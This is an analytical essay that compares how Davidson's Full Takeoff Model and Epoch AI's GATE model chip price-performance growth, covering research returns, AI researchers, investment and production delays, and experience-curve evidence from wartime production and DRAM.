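The research total is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI started from the 2022 research budgets of Intel ($17.5 billion), TSMC, AMD, Nvidia and ASML. It assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest firm spends half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum is about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up. More than half of it comes from the 95 firms whose budgets Epoch AI assumed rather than looked up. Davidson's figure for semiconductor research in 2022, about $80 billion, is reassuringly close.

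An error in this total would not change the path of H for a given percentage growth in spending. Epoch AI solves for θ from the initial growth rate, so a starting budget that is too high leads to a θ that is too low, and the two errors cancel. The total still affects how many more dollars GATE's planner must spend to double the budget.

To slow growth near the ceiling, Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by

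(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

where H_max is the ceiling and H₀ is the starting value. This term is 1 at the start and 0 at the ceiling. With the default ceiling five orders of magnitude above the start, every tenfold improvement removes a fifth of the original growth rate, in addition to the slowing that φ causes. After a thousandfold gain, the term has cut growth by 60%. A logistic curve of the kind Cotra used, with the same ceiling and starting point, would have cut it by only 1%. Two models can therefore have the same ceiling and still disagree for decades about how much it matters.

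Epoch AI follows a method of Davidson's and derives the ceiling from the energy that a calculation needs. It starts from an estimate that current chip technology could at best perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. If electricity falls to a cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP at the 4-bit figure. Spreading that over ten years gives 10²³ per year. However, the starting value of 10¹⁸ matches the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit numbers for both would put the ceiling near 10²². That is well within the range users can select, but each tenfold gain would then remove a quarter of the original growth rate instead of a fifth.

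### Why GATE's defaults give 1.8 instead of 5.2

The defaults for λ and φ imply an r of 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8, but the appendix to *GATE* cites Davidson's 5.2 as its estimate of the same ratio. The discrepancy comes from two steps of the derivation.

Epoch AI takes a λ of 0.4 from Erdil and colleagues' work on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and treats it as the exponent for human labour. Since the model's input is money, Epoch AI multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, the percentage by which research labour rises when spending rises by 1%, and gets a λ of 0.14. For φ, it divides the unconverted 0.4 by 5.2 and gets 0.0769. Because the conversion lowers λ but not φ, r falls to 35% of its intended value.

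This would be correct if 5.2 were a return to labour. Davidson measured it in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the conversion double-counts the cost of turning money into research. Epoch AI follows the same steps for software, where they make more sense because the software estimates it cites from Erdil and colleagues use counts of authors and of program tests as inputs rather than dollars. Epoch AI may have carried the procedure over from software to the hardware setting.

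One way to restore an r of 5.2 is to keep λ at 0.14 and lower φ to 0.0269 (0.14/5.2). The other is to keep φ at 0.0769 and return λ to 0.4. The two have different effects. The next table gives the improvement in price-performance over 25 years for three paths of research spending. Growth starts at 27.5% in every row, and the calculation leaves out the ceiling.

| λ | φ | r | Constant spending | Spending grows 5% a year | Spending grows 17% a year |
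|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed trend) | 0 | none | 970× | 970× | 970× |
| 1 (Davidson's simple form) | 0.192 | 5.2 | 80× | 820× | 11,000,000× |
| 0.4 | 0.0769 | 5.2 | 250× | 890× | 84,000× |
| 0.14 | 0.0269 | 5.2 | 550× | 940× | 4,300× |
| 0.14 (GATE's defaults) | 0.0769 | 1.8 | 250× | 380× | 1,200× |

If spending grows 5% a year, GATE's defaults give less than half the improvement of any row with an r of 5.2. Sustaining 27.5% growth in price-performance indefinitely would require spending to grow 15% a year under the defaults, compared with about 5% if r is 5.2. The ceiling lowers the figures further, cutting the default gain at 5% spending growth from about 380-fold to about 116-fold.

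The differences between the rows that share an r of 5.2 matter more to a modeller. When spending grows at 5% a year, these rows give nearly the same gains as one another and as the fixed trend, because spending grew at about that rate in the years used for the estimate. At 17%, the gains range from 4,300-fold to 11 million-fold, though GATE caps the gain at 100,000-fold. The ratio r determines the long-run growth rate of FLOP per dollar, and λ determines how quickly growth reaches that rate. Doubling the research budget overnight raises the growth rate only from 27.5% to 30.3% if λ is 0.14, but doubles it if λ is 1.

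The appendix puts hardware returns at around 5.2, so a user who reads it would not expect the model to use an r of 1.8, about a third of that. The appendix does not present 1.8 as a cautious choice, though Epoch AI could defend a low r on those grounds. It notes that modellers who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ to get more conservative results.

### How firmly the data support these numbers

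Erdil and colleagues show that fitting the law's three unknown parameters requires values of H for at least four dates, even if the data have no noise. Davidson's long-run series has three dates, so it can support only an estimate of the ratio r. Erdil and colleagues consider it suitable for rough calculations to estimate r by dividing one growth rate by another, but they give an example where this is misleading. The chess engine Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while the number of tests run on it grew by 23% a year, which suggests an r of 2.4. Fitting the full law to 255 measurements of the program's strength gives 0.83.

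Davidson's estimate avoids part of this problem because he divides by the growth of cumulative spending instead of annual spending. When λ is 1, his method comes close to a refinement that Erdil and colleagues derive from the exact solution, and it does not require steady growth. It still depends on λ being 1, which he cannot test with his data.

More data would not necessarily help, because research spending and chip performance have both risen roughly exponentially. If both curves were perfect exponentials, every pair of exponents with the right ratio would fit them equally well. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with Bloom's data on the whole US economy, where research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and φ separately, their 66 yearly observations are about as informative as three independent ones. This is also why Epoch AI borrowed λ for chip research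 from the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data, although the input there was the number of automated tests run each day, not human labour.

A correlation between research spending and productivity also does not show that spending causes progress. In the same US data, Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research input has no effect on productivity. Under the assumption that λ is positive, the same data give a fairly precise r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, but this estimate is reliable only if spending does cause progress. Erdil and colleagues say that a similar criticism applies to the other fields Bloom's team studied, which include the chip data behind Davidson's 5.2. They did find a significant effect for Stockfish, but they warn that people may put more work into a project because it looks promising. Chip companies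 could easily increase their research spending for the same reason.

The choice of which research to count can change r as much as any choice of statistical method. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that Bloom's findings are not robust to reasonable changes in the input measure, especially for Moore's law. According to figures in Davidson's report, Nvidia's research budget grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, while GPU price-performance grew 28% a year over nearly the same period, so r would be about 2 with Nvidia's budget as the input. That input is surely too narrow, since Nvidia's chips also depend on research at TSMC, ASML and many universities, but a measure limited to AI chips would push r in the same direction. Davidson also considered a broader measure covering all computing and electronics research, about $400 billion a year. He suggests that narrow research matters more over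 a few years, while companies adapt existing manufacturing to AI, and broad research matters more over decades, when progress needs new kinds of hardware.

The modellers do not claim much precision. Davidson describes the numbers in his investment chapter as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He calls the law the best available model of research, but means only that it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws. Bloom's team dropped several technologies because it could not match the research to the result. For example, many kinds of research made lighting cheaper, and the team did not know how to add them up. It published the cases in which it felt most confident, including chips.

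One objection is that current chip technology is nearing its physical limits. Davidson replies that the law already makes each gain harder than the last. His model also lowers r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its limit, and a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current one. These points answer the charge that he ignored limits, but they leave open when r will start to fall. The table of estimates helps little with this, since r was lower after 2008 than before but higher again for GPUs.

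A modeller should treat r and λ as the uncertain quantities and calculate φ as λ/r. Historical data constrain r, though only to between about 4 and 7 for Davidson's measure of research, and provide almost no information about λ. Drawing λ and φ independently from the ranges in *GATE* would discard the constraint on r, because those ranges allow any r from 0.06 to 100.

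## Adding AI researchers, investment decisions and production delays

A research law relates research effort to FLOP per dollar, but a modeller still has to decide who does the research, what sets the budget, and how long a better design takes to reach data centres. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model treats AI researchers in more detail than Epoch AI's *GATE*, which has the more detailed treatment of investment. Both models treat delays more crudely.

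### AI as a chip researcher

Davidson divides hardware research into many small tasks, an approach that the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* links to earlier work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. AI takes over a task once developers have completed a training run large enough to produce a system that can do it, and have enough compute to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people doing it. In Davidson's central scenario, a training run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ produces AI that can do all of them. He sets the requirements slightly lower for research tasks, so AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work might already do 40% of the work in AI and chip research.

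The starting number of human researchers hardly matters, because the training condition is nearly always what limits automation. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a figure of 16 million people in hardware research in 2022, which by its own account is 10 to 100 times too high.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, doubling the human effort on each remaining task. AI at least matches the old human output on the tasks it took over, so total research doubles. AI can do far more on its half than people did, but the extra work adds less and less because the human half becomes the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck limits this further gain to a factor of 4. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research by 2 to 8.

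For any automated share x, the limits are

minimum = 1/(1 − x)

maximum = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. It is negative when tasks depend on each other, and values further below zero mean tighter bottlenecks. Davidson uses −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies research by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The upper figures assume unlimited AI labour. They also describe only the immediate effect, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

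Chip research needs equipment as well as thought, for example to test materials and new designs. Davidson gives equipment a 30% share. In the simplest version of his model,

research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1 − f)) × C^(0.7f)

where K is equipment, L is human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 0.7 × f × 100% to the growth of research input. At f = 0.25 this is 17.5%, just above the 17% growth that Davidson expects from human budgets once spending takes off. Until AI does about a quarter of the cognitive work, rising human spending matters more. If human researchers and equipment keep growing at 17%, total research input grows at 32% a year when AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, 46% when it does half and 75% when it does all of them. Bottlenecks between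 tasks would raise the 25% threshold. For software research, Davidson suggests that about 35% is more realistic.

This simple version lets AI labour make up for missing equipment without limit, but the full model caps this effect. Open Philanthropy's summary says that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would make hardware research about 100 times faster, a figure Davidson describes there as a wild guess. His equivalent figure for the whole economy is only about 6.

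The cap affects results long before research reaches it. If equipment has a 30% weight, a cap of 100 implies a ρ of about −0.26 between equipment and cognitive labour. With that ρ, research responds as follows.

| Increase in cognitive labour, equipment fixed | Research with the 100-fold cap | Research in the simple version |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 5× |
| 100× | 13× | 25× |
| 1,000× | 29× | 126× |
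| 1,000,000× | 79× | 16,000× |

A thousand times as much thinking produces only 29 times as much research. The simple formula gives similar results while AI labour is scarce, but very different ones once it is abundant.

Davidson took the 30% equipment share from figures for research in general, not chip research. In those figures, labour receives between 65% and 90% of the money, depending on how one classifies some costs, which leaves 10% to 35% for equipment. The cap isn't based on chip research data either, and the automation thresholds aren't based on observations of AI at work in chip companies. Davidson expects AI to speed up chip design, and to help existing factories produce more, years before it can do all cognitive work.

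Evidence that AI speeds up chip design would help to estimate f, but a modeller could easily overstate the effect of faster design on FLOP per dollar. If design takes half the time needed to bring out a new chip and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. The other half might consist of physical tests and manufacturing trials, which faster design would not shorten.

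### Three feedback loops

Better AI can increase the supply of effective compute by improving algorithms, improving chips or helping to make more chips. Davidson describes a feedback loop for each. In all three, the additional effective compute goes to training more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and to running more copies on the tasks that AI already does.

| Loop | What AI improves | Condition for ever-faster growth | Davidson's estimate | Main delay |
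|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Efficiency of algorithms | r for software above 1 | r of 1.25 | Almost none, since every installed chip benefits |
| Chip technology | FLOP per dollar of new chips | 0.7 × r above 1 | 0.7 × 5.2 = 3.6 | Manufacturing the new design |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Technology must improve too | AI outweighs human investment at about 45% automation | Building factories, power plants and data centres |

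The condition for chip technology follows from the research law. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work while equipment and spending on chips stay constant. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar doubles the number of AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to H^0.7, where H is price-performance. Substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of H = constant × H^(0.7λ − φ)

Growth speeds up if 0.7λ is greater than φ, or equivalently if r is greater than about 1.4. Davidson's estimate of r is well above this threshold. Even the r of 1.8 implied by GATE's defaults is above it, although GATE has no such loop.

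However, a fixed amount of equipment eventually stops the acceleration. With the 100-fold cap, growth stops speeding up after cognitive labour has increased about 6,000-fold if r is 5.2, but after a little more than a tenfold increase if r is 1.8. The uncertainty about r therefore affects how long the loop keeps accelerating much more than whether it starts.

The software loop is closer to its threshold. Davidson first got an r of 2.5 from progress on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and halved it to 1.25 because researchers get unusually quick feedback there. His range of 0.8 to 5 includes values too low for the loop to accelerate. Even his central value of 1.25 would be too low if computing power for experiments had a fixed share of more than 20% in software research.

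In Davidson's model, AI raises output across the economy, and some of the extra output buys more chips. He assumes that spending on chips speeds up only as much as the economy does, which he considers conservative because companies would probably direct AI towards chip production first. With technology fixed, this loop produces fast but not accelerating growth, since doubling the machines and the AI workers only doubles output. As AI takes over all labour, Epoch AI's *GATE* approaches the same pattern. Growth accelerates only if algorithms or chips also improve.

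The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson notes that software and hardware could accelerate together even if neither would do so alone.

In his simulations, hardware progress speeds up late. The median doubling time of FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years ten years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, 2.7 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.3 years in the final year. Cotra uses a fixed doubling time of 2.5 years. A model with AI researchers therefore gives slightly slower hardware progress than a simple trend for most of the period before full automation, and faster progress only in the last few years.

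If the next doubling needs a million researcher-years and developers can run two million AI systems that each match a human researcher, that doubling takes six months. Davidson adds that limited equipment could slow it down.

### Who decides what to spend

In the Full Takeoff Model, human investment changes at the wake-up described earlier, when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Growth in people and equipment for hardware research then jumps from about 4% to 17% a year. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run starts to triple each year until it reaches a cap, and companies quickly assign more compute to AI researchers.

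*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's picture of AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Capabilities rise continuously in the model, but the growth rate of human budgets changes abruptly at wake-up. AI progress determines when wake-up happens, and the modeller chooses the size of the change. The budgets would keep growing at 17% even if frontier training stopped the day after wake-up.

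Davidson names two possible causes of wake-up, revenue from AI products and impressive demonstrations that attract investors, but models neither. He calls his treatment of investment "hacky" and lists the lack of modelled incentives as a limitation. Recent chip purchases look like a wake-up. In the Epoch AI sales data described earlier, spending on AI chips rose by 56% in the year to the end of 2025. Davidson expected worldwide spending on compute to double every three years after wake-up, or grow about 26% a year, but his figure covers more than AI chips, so the two are not fully comparable. Chip research also may not grow as much as chip purchases, although his simulations assume that the two tend to rise together.

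GATE replaces the switch with its planner's choice among chips, hardware research, software research, ordinary capital such as buildings, and consumption. Chips pay off soon because they can train or run AI immediately. Hardware research pays off later, through every chip the planner buys afterwards, so it is worth more when the planner expects to buy many chips. A planner that expects rapid automation therefore spends more on research before the automation happens, without a wake-up threshold.

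However, the planner's choices affect chip research only through spending. AI raises output, which can pay for more research, but it does not increase the amount of research each dollar buys. If AI researchers became a thousand times cheaper, a real budget would buy far more research, but the research equation in *GATE* would give the same progress from the same spending. Epoch AI defends total spending as a simple input that covers both human and automated research. Users can change λ to suit their view, but this alters the response to a bigger budget and does not make research cheaper as AI improves.

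Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raises a related objection. He praises how the model turns money from automation into new chip factories, which he thinks earlier takeoff models handled less well. But he calls its assumptions about research "fatal", because as far as he can tell they effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people. He also found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the paper, skimmed parts of it, and says he was unsure how the model treats some of these questions. He seems to be right about chip research, since the equation contains no measure of AI capability.

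A single planner also differs from a market in ways that can have opposite effects. Rival firms may buy chips early to avoid falling behind, which could raise spending above what the planner would choose. They may also duplicate one another's research. A chip seller with market power charges more than its costs, so buyers get fewer FLOP per dollar than the planner would, though the profits can pay for more research. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out competition, market power and the strategic timing of releases. GATE also produces no prices, wages or interest rates, so forecasters cannot check it against financial markets.

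Firms also capture only part of the value of their research, because others learn from it. GATE has an optional setting for this, the "R&D wedge". At its default of 8, the planner credits only an eighth of each research dollar. With λ at its default of 0.14, cutting effective research spending to an eighth lowers growth in FLOP per dollar only from 27.5% to about 21% a year. With a λ of 1, growth would fall below 4%. The printed formula for the extra growth from another research dollar lacks a division by the wedge, so anyone who rebuilds the model using the formula as printed will make research look about six times more rewarding instead of less.

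A second option makes the planner uncertain about automation. The planner considers several possible curves relating compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves match at first, but all except one level off before full automation. As training runs grow, the planner rules out the curves that no longer fit. This gives the planner a reason to wait before investing, although the uncertainty covers only what AI will be able to do, not the returns to chip research or the actions of rivals.

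Without such caution, the planner spends far more than any investor has. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article on compute growth, says the model "dubiously" makes it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI at once, nearly a quarter of annual world output. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, chipmakers and investors reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step, because an unnecessary thousandfold expansion would be ruinously expensive. Research budgets would then depend on past returns as well as expected ones.

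### From a better design to a larger compute stock

Unlike a better algorithm, a better chip has to go into production before it can be used. The Full Takeoff Model has an optional delay for this step, which Davidson sets at one year as an average over designs that existing factories (fabs) can make and designs that need a new fab. The new chip then takes more months or years to become a significant part of the world's computing capacity, because the model tracks the compute stock separately from annual chip production.

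The size of this second delay depends on how fast the stock is growing. Suppose that a new design doubles FLOP per dollar, that buyers keep to their planned spending, and that nothing else changes. Relative to the old path, the stock gains

share of the eventual gain after t years = 1 − e^(−xt)

where x is the capacity that buyers add each year as a fraction of the stock. If purchases only replace chips that wear out, at 30% a year, the stock gets 26% of the gain after one year and 59% after three. If buyers add 130% a year, it gets 73% after one year. A boom in chip purchases therefore also spreads new designs faster, and a slump leaves the world running on old ones.

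Epoch AI derived GATE's default depreciation rate of 30% from a single supercomputer, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 18,688 graphics processors and ran from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, but replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, often more than three years. This failure rate does not count working chips that owners retire because better ones exist. Owners may retire chips sooner when new ones improve quickly, so the depreciation rate arguably should not be constant in a model with AI researchers.

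GATE has no fixed waiting time for chips. It makes fast expansion expensive instead. If x is again the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the stock, the average cost of that capacity relative to its ordinary price is

cost multiple = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

The default for a is two years, and the default for the exponent χ is 4.

| Capacity added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost relative to the ordinary price |
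|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3× |
| 30% (enough to replace depreciation) | 2.3× |
| 50% | 3.8× |
| 100% | 10× |
| 200% | 39× |

Some evidence supports the two-year figure. Epoch AI cites a 2021 study by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, in which construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region. Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement. It uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes chip production is much harder to expand, because it depends on specialised machines, materials and packaging.

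At GATE's starting values, these frictions absorb most of the budget. The model begins in 2025 with $200 billion a year of investment in compute and a stock of about 10²⁸ FLOP per year, which would cost about $10 billion at the ordinary price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. With the frictions, the $200 billion buys only as much capacity as $13 billion would at the ordinary price, which roughly doubles the stock in a year after depreciation. Epoch AI got the 10²⁸ figure by dividing an estimate of about 10²⁹ for all AI hardware by ten, because not all of it would be available. If the stock started at 10²⁹, the same spending would expand it by only about 22%. Slow growth in the model can therefore come from this input rather than from the research parameters.

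The formula measures expansion in FLOP, not in chips or factories, so it penalizes adding capacity quickly even when the extra capacity comes from a better design. At the starting values, doubling FLOP per dollar initially increases the capacity that a fixed budget buys by only 26%. The rest of the gain comes as the stock grows. In reality, an existing fab can often produce the better design. GATE therefore probably understates the short-run value of chip research, and a version that measured expansion in factory output would avoid the problem.

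It may also understate how long large projects take, since the planner can always expand faster by paying more. Epoch AI's article makes this criticism of Epoch's own model. The article estimates lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI system, by looking at what limits expansion at each level of spending.

| Main constraint | One laboratory's compute investment | Lead time (years) |
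|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

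The delay reaches five years for a less than hundredfold expansion because the extra waiting adds up over successive investments. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five increases of 2.2-fold. Each is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the first takes about four months longer than before, the second eight months longer, and so on, for a total of about five years. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed year of extra delay per tenfold increase. Near its end, the article instead gives the central figure as eight months, which would reduce the total delay to about three and a half years. At four months, which the article considers plausible, the total would be under two years.

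Longer lead times limit the number of chips but don't directly affect FLOP per dollar. The limit applies to a laboratory's whole stock of chips, so its largest training runs can still grow if it devotes more of that stock to them. Epoch AI thinks these runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two this way. But longer lead times also delay investors who wait for results before paying for the next expansion, which could slow the growth of research budgets that depend on AI revenue.

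Data centres typically take one to two years to build, but xAI built Colossus, which has more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Davidson's model includes no delay between developing an AI system and using it. He expects such delays to be shorter in research and chip production than elsewhere, because these activities face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He still lengthens his overall takeoff estimate by about 30%, partly to allow for slow adoption and the time people need to move to other tasks.

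AI might shorten construction times, for instance by improving project planning or controlling construction robots. Epoch AI considers this speculative. Greenblatt lists it among the most important questions about takeoff and could not tell how GATE handles it. He also raises the possibility that very advanced AI could bypass the existing chip supply chain. A reader commenting on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* expects a rapid build-up of robots and other new technology to cause shortages of parts and materials that were not scarce before. ASML's chip-printing machines, which take 12 to 18 months to deliver, are an existing example of such a limit.

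## Testing the two assumptions against past data

Research laws and feedback loops are based on the assumption that effort makes chips cheaper. Past data fit that assumption well, but they fit a fixed trend almost as well. A forecaster needs a period when spending or output deviated from its usual trend to distinguish the two, and such periods are rare.

### Why two different laws fit the same record

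Economists studying this problem have mostly treated production, rather than research, as the driver of progress. Under an experience curve, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed this for aircraft in 1936. The alternative is a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production.

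Suppose that cost depends only on time, and that cumulative output also happens to grow exponentially:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

cumulative output = B × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives

cost = A × (cumulative output / B)^(−m/g)

This is an experience curve with exponent m/g. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and cumulative output doubles every year, each doubling of output coincides with a 24% fall in cost. A forecaster who plots cost against output on logarithmic axes will find a straight line and a "learning rate" of 24%, even if production experience did nothing to lower costs. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

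The same algebra applies when cumulative research spending replaces cumulative output, and the ratio m/g then becomes r, the returns to hardware research. Davidson would therefore have found the same r of 5.2 if chips had improved with time alone while research budgets happened to grow.

Irregular growth in output could help distinguish the two assumptions, but cumulative totals smooth out most irregularities. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give an example from US Air Force contracts between January 1942 and January 1944. The standard deviation of monthly growth was 4.7 percentage points for production but only about 0.6 points for cumulative production. On a logarithmic scale, cumulative production is then nearly a straight line in time. A regression that includes both time and cumulative production cannot separate their effects, and small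 changes to the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

### Forecasting 62 technologies

Even if two laws fit past data equally well, one might forecast better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to the data before a given year, forecast the costs of later years, and measured the errors. They repeated this for other starting years.

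Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Technologies differed from each other about ten times as much as the laws did, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing the right law. The two laws performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured experience exponents were close to Sahal's ratio m/g.

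Nagy and colleagues also tried a law by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A modeller who estimates the effects of both drivers together from past data can expect the same problem.

Averaging the forecasts from a time trend and an experience curve doesn't reduce the error much either. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the errors of the two methods usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when one is too optimistic about a technology, the other probably is too.

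Nagy and colleagues see some reason to prefer Wright's law for computing. Information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which a constant rate of progress cannot explain. But they say a proper test needs enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few.

### Nordhaus's objection

Cheaper goods usually sell better, so falling costs raise output even if output does nothing to costs. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that experience curves therefore overstate how much extra production lowers costs. In the version of his model that Lafond and colleagues present, two equations hold at once:

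cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

demand = D₀ × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here Z is cumulative output, b is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate of progress that would occur anyway. The elasticity ε measures how strongly demand responds to price, and d is the growth in demand from all other causes. If output grows exponentially, an experience curve fitted without a time trend has the exponent

(a + bd) / (aε + d)

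This is larger than b whenever a is positive and bε is below 1.

Suppose experience has no effect on costs, so b is zero. Costs fall by 20% a year for other reasons, demand would grow by 10% a year at constant prices, and ε is 1.8, a typical estimate for memory chips. Output then grows by 46% a year (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.1, in continuous rates). The fitted exponent is 0.2/0.46, or 0.43, so costs appear to fall by 26% with each doubling of output, but a government that paid for an extra doubling would not reduce them at all.

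Adding a time trend to the regression is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the problem that time and experience move almost together. In Nordhaus's data, adding a trend changed some experience estimates by more than a factor of ten. The estimates are therefore unreliable, but experience may still have an effect.

### Wartime production as an experiment

US military production in the Second World War largely avoids both problems. Battlefield needs drove demand, so low costs were not the main reason for high output. US defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 price was among the War Production Board's twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the board had cut the list to three, dropping price and putting speed of delivery first. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so it did not follow an exponential.

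Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how this helps. Monthly output peaked at 400 vehicles in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. An experience curve predicts this because cumulative output keeps rising even when monthly output falls. A time trend also predicts a continued fall, so one product is not enough to tell the two apart. Lafond and colleagues therefore combined three large datasets. The table converts their estimates into cost reductions per doubling of cumulative output.

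| Data | Series | Monthly fall in cost | Reduction per doubling, no time trend | Reduction per doubling, with time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 10 | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time each account for roughly half of the fall in costs, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Nordhaus was right about the direction of the error, since leaving out the time trend nearly doubles the estimated effect of experience in the second and third datasets. But experience still has an effect in all three datasets even with the trend included, which is the main reply to his critique.

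The evidence is weakest for contract prices, where the experience effect is not statistically significant once the regression includes a time trend and disappears if each branch has its own trend. The results also depend on how much the manufacturers had produced before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. Other plausible estimates raise the share due to time to as much as 70%.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to AI chips. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while most gains in FLOP per dollar come from new designs. The time trend also covers everything that does not depend on a product's own output, including federal research, which grew very fast during the war. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products, so they could not separate the effect of research from the rest of the trend. Their "exogenous"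 half may therefore include progress that depended on research funding, so it does not show how much progress would have happened without that funding.

As a rough sensitivity check, a modeller could still assume that half of past chip progress did not depend on semiconductor research. Dividing only the other half by the growth of cumulative research spending would cut Davidson's r from 5.2 to 2.6.

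### Learning in chip factories

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. They had quarterly shipment data for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, but no data on costs. They inferred each firm's costs from its market share, the market price and the elasticity of demand, assuming that firms with larger shares have larger mark-ups. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience. The usual figure for the industry was 28%, based on US price and output data for 1964 to 1975.

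When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rates for some generations changed a lot. The rate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1%, while the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. Such swings are typical when time and experience move together, so the average is more trustworthy than the figure for any one generation. Even the average is open to dispute, since a 1992 study by Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM after accounting for time and current output.

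More important for forecasters, experience with one generation helped noticeably with the next in only two of the seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1-megabit chips. This is probably because chipmakers learn largely by reducing the share of faulty chips. Early in a product's life, as many as 90% may be faulty. With practice, that share can fall below 10%, which cuts the cost of each working chip by a factor of up to nine. After that, better yields can reduce the cost by only another tenth. If the gains mostly start again with each generation, production experience can make a new chip cheaper for a few years, but it cannot explain decades of growth in FLOP per dollar, which depends on new generations developed through research.

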